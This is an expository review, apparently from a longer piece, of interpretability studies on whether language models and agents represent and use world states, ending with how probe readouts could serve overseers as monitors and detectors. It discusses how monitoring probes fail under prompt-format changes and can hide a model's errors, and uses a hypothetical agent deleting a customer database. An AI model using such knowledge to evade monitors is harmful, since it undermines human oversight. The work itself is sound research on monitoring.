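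We would learn little about the map experiments by giving each name a random label, because the probe is tested on new names and memorising the training names wouldn't help. A better control might move each country to a random position on the globe, keep its internal layout, and retrain the probe. If the probe did as well on the scrambled globe as on the real one, it would be learning the arrangement of the countries from its labels, as Gurnee and Tegmark feared.

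The other control, which the Othello and chess studies also used, is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses in its brain. The researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

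The 2025 paper applies this idea to the place names, using Pythia-160M, a very small language model. Probes on its token embeddings, the fixed vectors it starts from, already reached an R² of about 0.45. The paper compares the trained model with 100 copies that keep these embeddings but have random weights in all the later layers. At the last layer, the random copies reached about 0.38. The trained model did only somewhat better, although the difference was far too large to be chance. In another experiment, probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on random networks at any layer.

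A trained network can have learned something even if a random network also scores well. Beckmann and colleagues could read an intersection's coordinates almost perfectly from the taxi network trained on random walks, with an R² of 0.988. The same architecture with random weights gave 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude.

Different controls can also lead to different conclusions. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe labelled 96.3% of words correctly on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so by accuracy ELMo's training seems to have added very little. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

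### Whether the model uses its map

Besides decoding with probes, Gurnee and Tegmark did some small interventions on individual neurons. They found a neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activation tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. When they gave the model prompts saying that a work "was written in 19", fixing this neuron at different values was enough to change the predicted decade. They also switched off neurons that tracked location. Switching off one did the most damage to predictions of climate categories for tropical places, while switching off another mostly damaged predictions of the word "Europe" after phrases like "one of the oldest cities in".

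These neurons affect the output, and static embeddings can't explain that effect because the baseline only concerns decoding, as Barenholtz explicitly says. But the damage looks as much like the loss of an association with the tropics or with Europe as like the loss of a position on a map.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, intervened on the map more directly in two models with under two billion parameters. They edited the activations for a city's name so that a probe's estimate of the city's location moved closer to the true coordinates. A classifier applied to the last layer then named the city's country more accurately, and so did the model itself in its next-word predictions. Edits in the opposite direction made both less accurate.

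This is evidence that the models use whatever the probe reads. It is weaker evidence that they use a map, because a place's true coordinates determine its country, so moving the activations towards those coordinates may only strengthen the country feature. It would be more convincing if shifting a town's represented location within its country changed the model's answer about which city is nearest.

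### Why a game board is stronger evidence

Static embeddings contain only co-occurrence information, so they are about as close as any program comes to fitting the strong reading of the mechanism claim. If researchers can decode much of the map from them, then decoding a map from Llama-2 can't refute that claim. The map results do count against the idea that text carries no information about how the world is arranged, but not against Bender and Koller's claim about meaning.

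A city's location rarely varies between texts. Lima is on the coast of Peru in nearly every text that mentions it, so one fixed vector for the name can store that fact. The colour of a square in Othello, however, changes during the game. After the moves D3, C3, F5, E3, the disc on D4 is white, but after D3, E3, F5, C3, it is black. Black plays D3 and F5 in both games, and White plays C3 and E3, so an average of fixed vectors for the four moves is the same in both, and no probe could recover the colour of D4 from it. Othello-GPT has to compute that colour from the order of the moves, and the edits to its internal board representation showed that it uses the result.

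Most of what an overseer would want to know about an AI agent changes with events, like the colour of the disc on D4 in Othello, rather than staying fixed like the position of Lima. Whether a payment has gone through depends on what has happened so far, and the record may use much the same words either way. A probe for such a fact could score well by picking up vocabulary that usually accompanies it, then fail when the vocabulary doesn't match the facts. Barenholtz recommends comparing every probe with static embeddings of the same text, which takes little compute and needs no access to the model, and testing it on cases where the facts differ from what the words suggest. For example, "The museum moved from Lima to Oslo" and "The museum moved from Oslo to Lima" contain the same words, so only a system that takes account of their order can tell where the museum is now.

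## Tracking situations described in a prompt

Othello-GPT worked out the colour of D4 from the order of the moves and then used the result. To follow a museum from Lima to Oslo, a general language model has to do something similar for a text it has never seen. Unlike the moves in Othello, the text can leave facts open, and most of the model's many tasks don't depend on the facts it settles. The text can also introduce any object with any property, so the model needs some way to attach facts to things that first came up a sentence ago. And the model has to set up the state as it reads, without having trained on millions of examples of that particular situation. (Agents trained in grid worlds are an intermediate case.)

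### Beakers and treasure chests

Before Othello-GPT existed, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, studied whether language models track the situations a prompt describes. They used BART and T5, two models trained on ordinary text, and two kinds of story. The first kind lists the contents of some beakers, then gives human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The second comes from a text-adventure generator, and in it a player opens chests and picks up keys. Taking the only key out of a chest leaves the chest empty, even if the text never mentions that.

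They fine-tuned the models on these stories, then trained linear probes to recover the state at the end of each text. For the adventures, the probe labeled statements such as "the chest is open" as true, false or unknown. The table shows how often the probe got everything right about a single item (a beaker, an object or a pair of objects) and how often it got the whole state right.

| Source of the prediction | Beakers: one item | Beakers: whole state | Adventures: one item | Adventures: whole state |
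|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned on the stories | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| T5, ordinary training only | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Network with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

The figures for single items are less impressive when compared with the last row, because most beakers keep their contents and a probe can score well without tracking anything. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) reports that a 2023 reanalysis traced most of the original accuracy to such trivial cases. Assuming no change almost never gets a whole state right, so the figures for whole states suggest that the models did encode some changes, but rarely all of them.

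Li and colleagues also edited the model's representation of the state. They made two versions of a text about beakers, adding a sentence that emptied the first beaker in version A and one that emptied the second beaker in version B. They then copied the activations for the words describing the second beaker from version B into version A. No real text had produced this mixture, but if those activations carry the beaker's contents, the model should continue as if both beakers were empty. T5's continuations were consistent with both being empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited versions. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

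So these models used the encoded state, at least in simple stories. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show whether the models' mistakes come from errors in that state. They also point out that a handful of beakers is much simpler than Bender and Koller's coconut catapult.

The design of BART and T5 probably helped. In both models, the activations for an early word can include information from later sentences, so the activations for "the second beaker" at the start of a text can encode the beaker's final contents. In Llama, Gemma and most other current language models, a word's activations depend only on the text up to that word, so later events can't update them. These models have to represent the new state elsewhere, if they represent it at all.

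### What the last token holds

Current models answer questions about such stories well. Drożdż and Heilbron gave 48 people and a range of models short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place. When people had to name an object's final location themselves, they were right 87.2% of the time for the simplest stories and 65.0% for the hardest ones they saw. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, were almost always right. On an easier version of the task, even a model with 410 million parameters did about as well as people. The models could still do the task when invented words replaced the objects' names, so they weren't just guessing where such objects usually go. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, who had at most 40 seconds to read each story, while a model can look back at the text.

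A model could get these answers right by updating a record of the situation after every sentence. It could also wait for the question and then work out the answer from the text. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tried to tell which, using texts like this one:

"The lamp is in Box 0, the pear is in Box 1, the drum and the coin are in Box 2. Put the rope into Box 1. Remove the coin from Box 2. Move the drum in Box 2 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the"

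The correct continuation lists the pear, the rope and the drum. The real texts had seven boxes, up to 12 changes and 100 possible objects. The researchers trained three kinds of linear probe on the activations for the final "the":

- Mention probes report whether the text has mentioned an object at all. Here that is true of all five objects, including the coin.
- Local probes report whether an object is in the box that the question is about. Here that is true of the pear, the rope and the drum.
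- Global probes report which box each object is in, if any. Here they should place the lamp in Box 0 and the coin nowhere, although the question is about neither.

If the model kept a complete record, all three kinds of probe should succeed. In CodeLlama-13B, a model trained heavily on code, the local probes reached nearly 90% accuracy for the objects mentioned in the text (chance is about 50%), but the global probes stayed below 30% (chance is about 12%). The mention probes did well, so the activations contained some information about the other boxes' objects, but not which box each was in. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

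The complete state might have been somewhere else, so Tang and colleagues also probed at the box number in each sentence that describes a change, trying to read only that box's current contents. In Llama-3.1-70B, the probes found 51% of the objects in the box, but only 15% of the objects they predicted were there. The models also didn't seem to work through the changes one at a time from layer to layer after the question, since the box's earlier contents were no easier to read in earlier layers.

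These negative results come from linear probes, which could miss a complete state, as the black-and-white probes missed Othello-GPT's board. The probed texts also contained no worked examples. In that format, Llama-3.1-70B listed a box's exact contents 26% to 56% of the time, depending on how many changes affected the box. With two worked examples in the prompt, this rose to between 57% and 91%. A model that answers better may also hold more of the state.

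### Applying the changes when the question comes

Tang and colleagues also partly explained how a model can answer correctly without a complete record. When the question names a box, certain attention heads attend to objects linked to that box earlier in the text and make the model more likely to name them. "Put" creates such a link much as the opening description does. "Remove" marks the object in a way that later makes the model less likely to name it.

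The mark that affects the answer doesn't specify a box, so the models treat a removed object as gone from every box. This causes no errors as long as each object exists only once and the instructions make sense. Tang and colleagues therefore predicted that the models would fail on three new kinds of text.

| New kind of text | CodeLlama-13B wrongly omits the object | Llama-3.1-70B wrongly omits the object |
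|---|---|---|
| The text removes the hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from one box, then puts it in another | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures of the first two kinds. The first kind is a slightly odd test because a person might also assume the writer had mixed up the boxes. The second is a plain error about the state of the world. Llama-3.1-70B almost never made the third kind of error, so it must have some way to account for the order of events.

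*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In its texts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then swaps the contents of R and S and asks what R contains. Oh and Demberg replaced activations at one position after another in four Gemma and Llama models, and found that the models retrieve "sock" from the place where the text first mentions it, not from a record stored with Box R and updated at the swap. The swap only changes the position the models retrieve from, and it mostly takes effect when the question comes.

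In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of these questions, compared with 34% for random sets of heads. One group of heads seems to act as a pointer. When Oh and Demberg made these heads attend as they would in a text where the answer was in the other position, the model shifted strongly towards "rabbit".

In one sense, the model has the complete state, because its activations across the whole text contain what it needs to answer a question about any box. But the answer still has to be worked out from them, just as a balance has to be worked out from a bank statement that lists only transactions.

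### Reading a whole situation

This makes it hard to read a complete situation model from one place in a network. An overseer who probes an agent's latest token may find only what the agent needs for its next word. The probe might not show whether the agent is spending real money, for example, if the last sentence wasn't about money.

The overseer could add a question to a copy of the text and read the activations there, as the local probes do. This requires thinking of the right question, and it shows what the model computes when given that question, which may differ from what affected its behaviour without it. Alternatively, the overseer could combine readings from many positions into a statement, as propositional probes do.

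*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) shows how the second option can mislead. In its stories, people walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. If Mary carries the football to the garden, the football is there too, even if the text states only where Mary went. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the end of each sentence located 42.0% of the objects correctly and never got a whole story right.

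Liu then built a readout that keeps its own running estimates of where each person is and who holds each object, and applies the rule that an object moves with its holder. It located 98.1% of the objects and got 82.8% of whole stories right. But it still located 98.5% of the objects when Liu gave it only the fixed vectors for the words in each sentence, before the language model had processed them. The readout could therefore do all the tracking itself, so its success is no evidence that Qwen had tracked anything.

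An overseer who only wants to know where the football is can use any accurate method. But if they want to know where the model takes the football to be, a readout that works out the true location independently will mislead them when the model is wrong, because it will show the correct location and hide the model's error.

### A map that the model can't use

The box studies concern completeness. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found a problem with use. They arranged ordinary words in a grid, which the model never sees. A smaller version might look like this:

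```
drum   city   pear
coin   lamp   rope
wing   fork   milk
```

The model reads a long random walk through the grid, such as "drum, city, lamp, coin, wing, fork". Earlier work showed that the activations for neighbouring words become more alike as the walk goes on, until their arrangement resembles the grid. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this in three Gemma-3 models and OLMo-2-13B. They then tested whether the models could use the arrangement.

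In the first test, the model only had to name a possible next word. It did this reliably when it could continue the walk directly. It did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and the answer had to come in the model's reply, a few formatting tokens later, even though the grid was at least as clear in its activations.

In the second test, the model saw word pairs that followed a rule, such as "drum → wing" and "city → fork", and had to complete "pear →". The rule was to move two steps down the grid, so the answer was "milk". On four-by-four grids, the models were right at most about 40% of the time. They did no better when the rule was one step down, where picking any neighbour seen in the walk would already be right 33% of the time. When the prompt simply listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues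 call a representation inert if it is decodable but plays no part in the response.

They also tested Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, leading closed models of 2025 that write out their reasoning before they answer. These models did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models answered almost perfectly when given the coordinates. Nobody outside the companies could examine the activations, so it is unclear whether the models lacked the map or failed to use it.

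### Worked examples from other grids

The failure seems to depend a good deal on the prompt. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 worked examples before the same kind of problem. Each example had its own walk, pairs and correct answer, with the words in different places, so the model couldn't copy the answer. Accuracy rose in all nine models tested, six open and three closed. GPT-6.1-Terra, a closed model, exceeded 80% with 32 examples, even with its written reasoning turned off.

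Probes could read the grid about equally well however many examples came first, so the examples don't seem to give the model a better map. To test whether the examples make the model use the map more, Matsutani and colleagues erased the directions that encode the grid in three Qwen3 models, and erased random directions as a control. Relative to the control, erasing the grid did more damage with 16 examples than with none in all 15 combinations of model and grid, and the difference was statistically significant in 12.

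That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nearly all of the change was in the control, which erased random directions. For the smallest Qwen3 model on the four-by-four grid, erasing the map lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.12 without examples and by 0.11 with 16. Erasing random directions lowered it by 0.22 without examples and by 0.05 with 16.

Models can also improve by elimination. On a four-by-four grid, only eight words have another word two steps to their right, and no word appears in more than one of these pairs. The six pairs in the prompt and the word in the question use up 13 of the 16 words, leaving three possible answers. A model can learn from the worked examples to pick one of these three without any map. Shuffling the walk, which destroys the information about the grid, reduced the Qwen3 models' accuracy only slightly. It made a clear difference in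 the closed models, and their choices among the three remaining words were well above chance. So some models probably use the map when given examples, but elimination accounts for a large part of the gain.

The examples also moved the map to different directions in the activations. Probes trained on prompts with examples failed on prompts without them, even though the walk was identical and a newly trained probe could still recover the grid. Someone monitoring a model with a probe trained on one style of prompt could lose the signal when the style changed, and might wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented the fact.

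### Current facts and outdated answers

The finding that world states can be decoded from a model has carried over from Othello models to general language models more easily than the findings that the model uses those states and that they are complete. This is perhaps to be expected, because a model uses a decodable fact only if training has taught it to do so for the task at hand, and training gives it little reason to keep a complete record when it can look back at the text.

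Models can also fail to use information that a probe can read from their activations in tasks much closer to an agent's work. For *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) wrote dialogues in which a user's preferences change, for instance from gluten-free meals to Mediterranean ones. Asked for the latest preference, models often gave an old one. The researchers trained a linear probe to pick the current preference out of 21 candidates, using the final layer's activations as the model answered. When the model gave an old preference, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. With shuffled labels, the figure was at most 6.4%.

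Anyone monitoring the model with this probe would have concluded that the model represented the user as wanting Mediterranean food, even while it answered "gluten-free". In Qwen, attention favoured the old values more strongly when the model answered incorrectly. Redirecting attention to the current value corrected most of these errors in several model families, at least when the question asked for the value directly.

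Larger models make similar mistakes when the history is long enough. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations, such as moving parcels between warehouse slots, and asked for the current contents of a slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and another nine of its responses ran out of space. Both models got all 40 right when given the final state instead of the log. Without access to the activations, researchers can't tell whether the models had lost the current state or still encoded it but based their answers on something else.

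## Agents in test environments with a known state

In Guo and colleagues' dialogues, models often gave an outdated answer even though a probe could still recover the current one from their activations. An agent with the same problem would take a wrong action. Researchers can measure how often an agent's actions fail to match the state encoded in its activations by using small test environments, where a program provides the true state and the best action at every step.

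Some of the evidence comes from what agents write. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model chose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Before each choice, it calculated a score for every option, giving higher scores to those that had paid well or that it had rarely tried. In its reasoning, the model identified the highest-scoring option 89% of the time, but it often chose a different one, a mismatch known as the knowing-doing gap.

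Reasoning before acting can narrow the gap between recognising that a tool is needed and using it. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested models on tasks that all required an external tool. One Qwen3 model recognised the need without using the tool 43 percentage points more often than it used the tool without recognising the need. For the version that reasons first, the difference was 2 points.

### What the agent doesn't know and what it doesn't use

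An agent can do badly because it misjudges the state or because it fails to act on its judgment. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) points out that the usual comparison, with an ideal player who can see everything, doesn't separate these causes. In its test, agents manage an inventory for 26 simulated weeks, and the reference player sees only the same noisy clues as they do. The agents' written rationales help show whether they misjudged the state or failed to act on it.

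Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, make a similar separation using an agent's activations. A probe assigns a probability b(s) to each possible state s, and v(s, a) is the value of taking action a in that state. The calculation needs three averages:

- K is the value the agent could expect if it learned the true state before choosing: K = Σ b(s) maxₐ v(s, a).
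- B is the value of the best single action, given the uncertainty: B = maxₐ Σ b(s) v(s, a).
- C is the value of the action c that the agent actually chose: C = Σ b(s) v(s, c).

The expected regret, K − C, is the sum of the belief-action gap, R = B − C, and the value of perfect information, I = K − B. The agent loses R by not taking the action that the decoded state favours. It would lose I even if it made the best choice, because the state is uncertain.

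Suppose a probe gives a probability of 0.7 that a key is on the left and 0.3 that it is on the right. Going to the correct side is worth 1 and going to the wrong side is worth 0. The agent goes right, which has an expected value of 0.3. Going left would have had an expected value of 0.7, and an agent that knew where the key was would get 1. The regret is therefore 0.7, of which R is 0.4 and I is 0.3. If the agent had gone left, R would have been 0 and the regret would have been 0.3, all of it due to uncertainty.

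### A key, a door and 3,194 decisions

Okcu and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The model moves through a nine-by-nine text grid, where it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it sees the whole current grid and whether it holds the key, but no record of earlier moves. The data cover 200 runs and a total of 3,194 decisions.

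Probes estimated the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. One set of probes used the last three tokens of the prompt and another used the last three tokens of the reasoning. To pair the first set with an action, the researchers made the model choose without reasoning. They inferred the values of the states by finding those that made the agent's moves most likely.

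| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap (R) | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information (I) | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Exact position decoded correctly | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position decoded to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

After reasoning, the agent's moves fit the decoded state better, even though the probes locate the agent less precisely. (Random guessing would be right about the exact position 2.6% of the time.) So reasoning doesn't seem to improve the agent's moves by giving it a more precise estimate of its position.

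The drop in probe accuracy needn't mean that the agent loses track of its position. The grid is still in the text, so the model can look its position up, and by the end of its reasoning it mostly needs to produce a move. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the same model's activations on similar grids contained more about the layout before reasoning and more about the next move afterwards. They also found its actions "broadly consistent" with the rough map they decoded, which suggests that the gap isn't large everywhere. If the position is only harder to decode at the last few tokens, *I* partly measures the probe's uncertainty instead of the agent's.

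R depends on the inferred values, so if those are poorly estimated, a consistent move can look like a failure to act on the decoded state. On states left out of the fitting, the values predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the fall in R may therefore come from the value model fitting better after reasoning. R still fell on states that the probes had not seen in training, from 0.316 to 0.199.

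Okcu and colleagues also trained value models on the best possible moves instead of the agent's own. In a separate four-room grid, this raised prediction accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations therefore contain enough information to work out a good move, although the value model may do some of the computation.

In the three clearest cases of knowing and not acting, the agent walked into a wall, although the model correctly answered that the way was blocked when researchers asked it about the same grid. Those answers came from separate runs, so they show that the model could recognise the wall when asked, but they don't show whether it had done so when it chose its move.

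### What changes the next move

Okcu and colleagues tracked the agent's preferred move by interrupting its reasoning at many points and forcing a choice. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the agent also stated a choice in its reasoning, and its preferred move had almost always settled before then, typically about 520 tokens earlier.

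These changes in preference rarely coincided with corrections about the state. The researchers repeatedly asked the model six questions about its situation, such as whether there was a wall to its left. The preferred move changed 682 times, and any of the six answers became right or wrong at the same moment in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

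The text of the reasoning strongly affected the model's choice of move. The researchers added a sentence to the model's unfinished reasoning, stating that the second most likely move was correct. When the model had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the suggested move. When that probability was above 0.95, it still switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the move only 9.6% of the time.

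Editing activations gave much less control. When the researchers added a direction associated with a particular move to the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens, the model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with activations from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

Edits to Othello-GPT's representation of the board, by contrast, reliably changed its moves. But the two experiments aren't equivalent. The grid-world edits targeted the choice of move, at a place where a probe could detect how settled that choice was, rather than the agent's encoded position. They also left the drawing of the grid and most of the reasoning intact, so the model could have recovered its original choice from those. The researchers also had no edit known to work in this model for comparison.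 The result suggests that a good readout may not provide a good means of control, but it doesn't show that the agent ignores its representation of the grid.

### Games with something to infer

The agent can see the entire grid world. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b on games in which the agent has to infer hidden information.

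The simplest test environments are matrix games, in which two players choose A or B at the same time and a table gives their payoffs. The opponent follows a fixed but hidden strategy, such as playing A 70% of the time. The second environment is a simplified form of poker where each player holds one private card. In the third, The Chameleon, every player except one knows a secret word. Everyone says a word related to it, and then the players try to identify who was bluffing.

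The researchers compared linear probes with the model's own answers to direct questions about the hidden facts. The probes were more accurate for four of the five facts: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of a matrix game (the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching), the opponent's card and the identity of the bluffing player. The model's answers were more accurate for the secret word. For that fact, the researchers had no trained probe and instead compared the activations with the model's fixed vectors for the candidate words, which is a much cruder method.

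The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they were trained on many games with known answers, while the model answered with no practice. A trained probe can correct for a consistent bias that remains in the model's answers. In the grid world, asking the model was more accurate than probing it. On 15 states, the model's answers about adjacent walls were always right, while probes used after reasoning were right for 73% to 93% of walls, depending on the direction.

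### How much better the agents could have played

For matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues also calculated what the model would have earned by acting on its decoded beliefs. Suppose the probe estimates that the opponent will play A with probability 0.8 and B otherwise. If the model's action A pays 3 against A and 9 against B, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.2. If action B pays 6 against A and 2 against B, its expected payoff is 5.2, so B is the better choice.

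Following this rule would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. That count includes tiny gains, because the baseline used the probabilities that the model gave to both actions, and any probability on the worse action lowers the expected payoff. The average payoffs are more informative. Llama's own play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play. Acting on the decoded beliefs would have achieved 96.2% of the remaining improvement.

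So these models scored far fewer points than they could have, but it is less clear that they did so by neglecting a belief about the opponent. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in half of the games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In a sample game from the paper, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on the opponent's action, and A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A model that plays A there has failed to use the payoff table, whatever it believes about the opponent.

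A bias toward the letter "A" explains some of the losses. Llama often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was called "A", but a lower and widely varying probability when it was called "B". The bias stayed with the letter when the researchers swapped the order of the options.

They also tried to change the models' beliefs. Adding the probe's direction to the activations moved the models' play towards how they would play against the corresponding opponent in about 70% of matrix games, where chance is 50%. In poker, the effect on gpt-oss-20b was about chance level. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' actions much more, but didn't consistently improve their payoffs.

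Newer models do better in the simplest games. These models are closed, so Sobotka and colleagues used the models' stated beliefs instead of probes. GPT-5.4 mini would have earned a higher payoff in 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games if it had acted on its stated beliefs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before choosing, had mostly lost the preference for particular letters.

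### Whether the probe does the inference itself

Liu's readout of the football's location did all the tracking itself, and a probe in a matrix game could do something similar. It might extract the opponent's past moves from the activations and compute the opponent's strategy from them, even if the model had never computed it.

As a check, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor directly on the information in the prompt: the past moves and payoffs, the payoff table and the round number, plus the candidate strategies or payoff tables when the opponent could be one of two types. This predictor did no better than chance at identifying the equilibrium or the opponent's type, while the probes on Llama's activations scored well above chance. A weighted sum of the raw information can't give either answer, so the model must have done at least some of the computation.

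A second check measured how much the activations shorten a message that lists the opponent's type in every game. The sender may use a probe to compress the list, but has to train it on the part already sent, so a probe that needs many examples saves little. In Llama's early layers there was almost no saving, while at layer 40 the message was 1.85 times shorter. This suggests that the type becomes easy to read only after the model has processed the prompt through many layers, which would be surprising if the probe were working out the type by itself.

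For the opponent's strategy, however, the predictor trained on the prompt did nearly as well as the probe. Estimating how often an opponent plays A takes little more than counting. The 95% figure is also based on the belief about the opponent's strategy, so an observer who counted the opponent's moves could have given the model nearly the same advice without looking inside it.

The opponent's type was hardest to decode when the model had to derive it from two possible payoff tables. Yet in that condition Llama chose the best action against the opponent's true type 94% of the time, more often than when the type was easier to decode. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the model may have chosen its action directly from the past moves and payoffs, without working out the type.

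### What "belief" means in these studies

"Belief" here is defined by how the researchers measure it. Okcu and colleagues use it for the probabilities that their probes assign to states, and warn against taking it as evidence of human-like thought. For Sobotka and colleagues, a belief is the most accurate estimate of a hidden fact that a linear probe can recover when the model chooses its action. They can measure accuracy because a game has a correct answer. They don't assume that the model uses the estimate.

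*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes that a representation counts as a belief to the extent that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model. If use is part of what makes something a belief, the phrase "belief-action gap" is close to a contradiction. One could therefore argue that an agent that walks into a wall doesn't believe at that moment that the wall is there, even if a probe or its answer to a separate question suggests that it does.

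Sobotka and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection, that the probe captures only part of what drives the action. They answer that the next layers could still easily read the accurate estimate, but the model failed to use it. That seems right, but it is a claim about what information was available. "Unused information" would describe the finding with less risk of suggesting that the agent held two conflicting views.

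### Agents that overlook or invent things

An agent can also fail to update its representation of the state when it sees something new. Sobotka and colleagues found a mild form of this in Llama's activations as it played matrix games. The model's estimate of its opponent's type changed by about the right amount after each early move, but by too little after later ones.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong et al., 2026) describes a stronger form, called belief inertia, in agents that do household tasks in a text-based simulation. An agent looking for a knife may read that one is on the table and still search elsewhere. Wang, Leong and colleagues collected 100 such cases and measured the agent's beliefs by asking it yes-or-no questions rather than reading its activations. They took the model's preference for "yes" over "no" given everything that had happened and subtracted its preference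 given only the question.

Before the relevant action, the agents favoured neither answer. After acting, but before seeing the result, they strongly favoured a wrong one. Seeing the result weakened this preference only slightly. When Wang and colleagues added a description of the true state to the text, the answers became correct and the agents completed more tasks. They conclude that the failure to update was the main obstacle. But the added text also gave the agents a direct hint, which might have helped whatever had caused the original mistake. And because the measure relies on answers, it can't rule out that the activations encoded information about the knife all along.

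The proposed remedy is to have the agent write down what it expects to see, compare this with what it sees, and then update a written summary of the situation. For a three-billion-parameter model already trained by trial and error, success in unfamiliar household tasks rose from 70.8% to 79.1%. The much larger DeepSeek V3.2 gained about two points with its best prompting method. An overseer can also read the written summary, though the agent may not act on it.

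In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) read a model's activations. They gave Qwen2.5-7B tasks on live websites, along with a list of the actions possible on each page. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6% weren't on the list. When looking for a used Tesla, for example, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't listed, although it could have clicked on "Shop".

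A linear probe on the last token of the prompt often predicted this before the model had written a word. Given one invented and one valid action, it ranked the invented one as more suspicious about 80% of the time. Editing the activations also worked far better than in the grid world. Pushing them along a probe's direction as the model began to name the page element corrected 85% of the inventions but turned 7% of valid actions into inventions. If those rates held for all the actions, the share of invented ones would fall from about a third to about a tenth.

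When the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in the data format JSON, the probe became much less accurate and the edit lost much of its effect, so the direction was partly tied to the prompt's format. The probe also predicts a kind of mistake rather than a state of the world. It doesn't show whether the model represented the page as having a search box or continued with a plan that usually works.

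### What a monitor gains and loses

Suppose an agent deletes a customer database. If a probe shows that the agent represented the database as a test copy, the developers should look at what caused that mistake. If the probe shows that the agent represented the database as real, better information probably wouldn't have prevented the deletion, and the developers have to ask why the agent deleted it anyway. The action alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, so a probe can be useful in an investigation even when it predicts behaviour poorly.

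The same readout is less useful as a safeguard before the agent acts. An overseer who sees that the agent represents the database as real can't conclude that it will be careful, since the agent in the grid did not avoid every wall it could report. Failing to find a state isn't conclusive either, because Llama played best against the opponents whose type was hardest to decode.

Information about the state can still improve a forecast. Okcu and colleagues tried to predict when an agent that currently preferred a best move would switch to a worse one within the next three sentences of its reasoning. Forecasts based on the agent's forced choices scored 0.273, where perfect warnings would score 1 and random ones 0.066. Adding the agent's answers to questions about the grid raised the score to 0.334. Because this information came from questioning the agent, the result doesn't directly show whether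 probes would help.

An overseer could also train a probe to predict the bad action directly, without decoding the state, as Aghzal and colleagues did. They trained theirs on hundreds of invented page elements. There may be no real examples of the actions that worry overseers most, and a probe trained on staged examples could fail, as theirs did when the format of the list changed.

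## Readouts tested as detectors

Developers can test a readout without settling whether the model has beliefs. They collect cases in which the model's output departs from what the model seems to represent, mix them with ordinary cases, and see which ones the readout flags. The detection rate is the share of departures it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary cases it flags.

### Turning activations into statements

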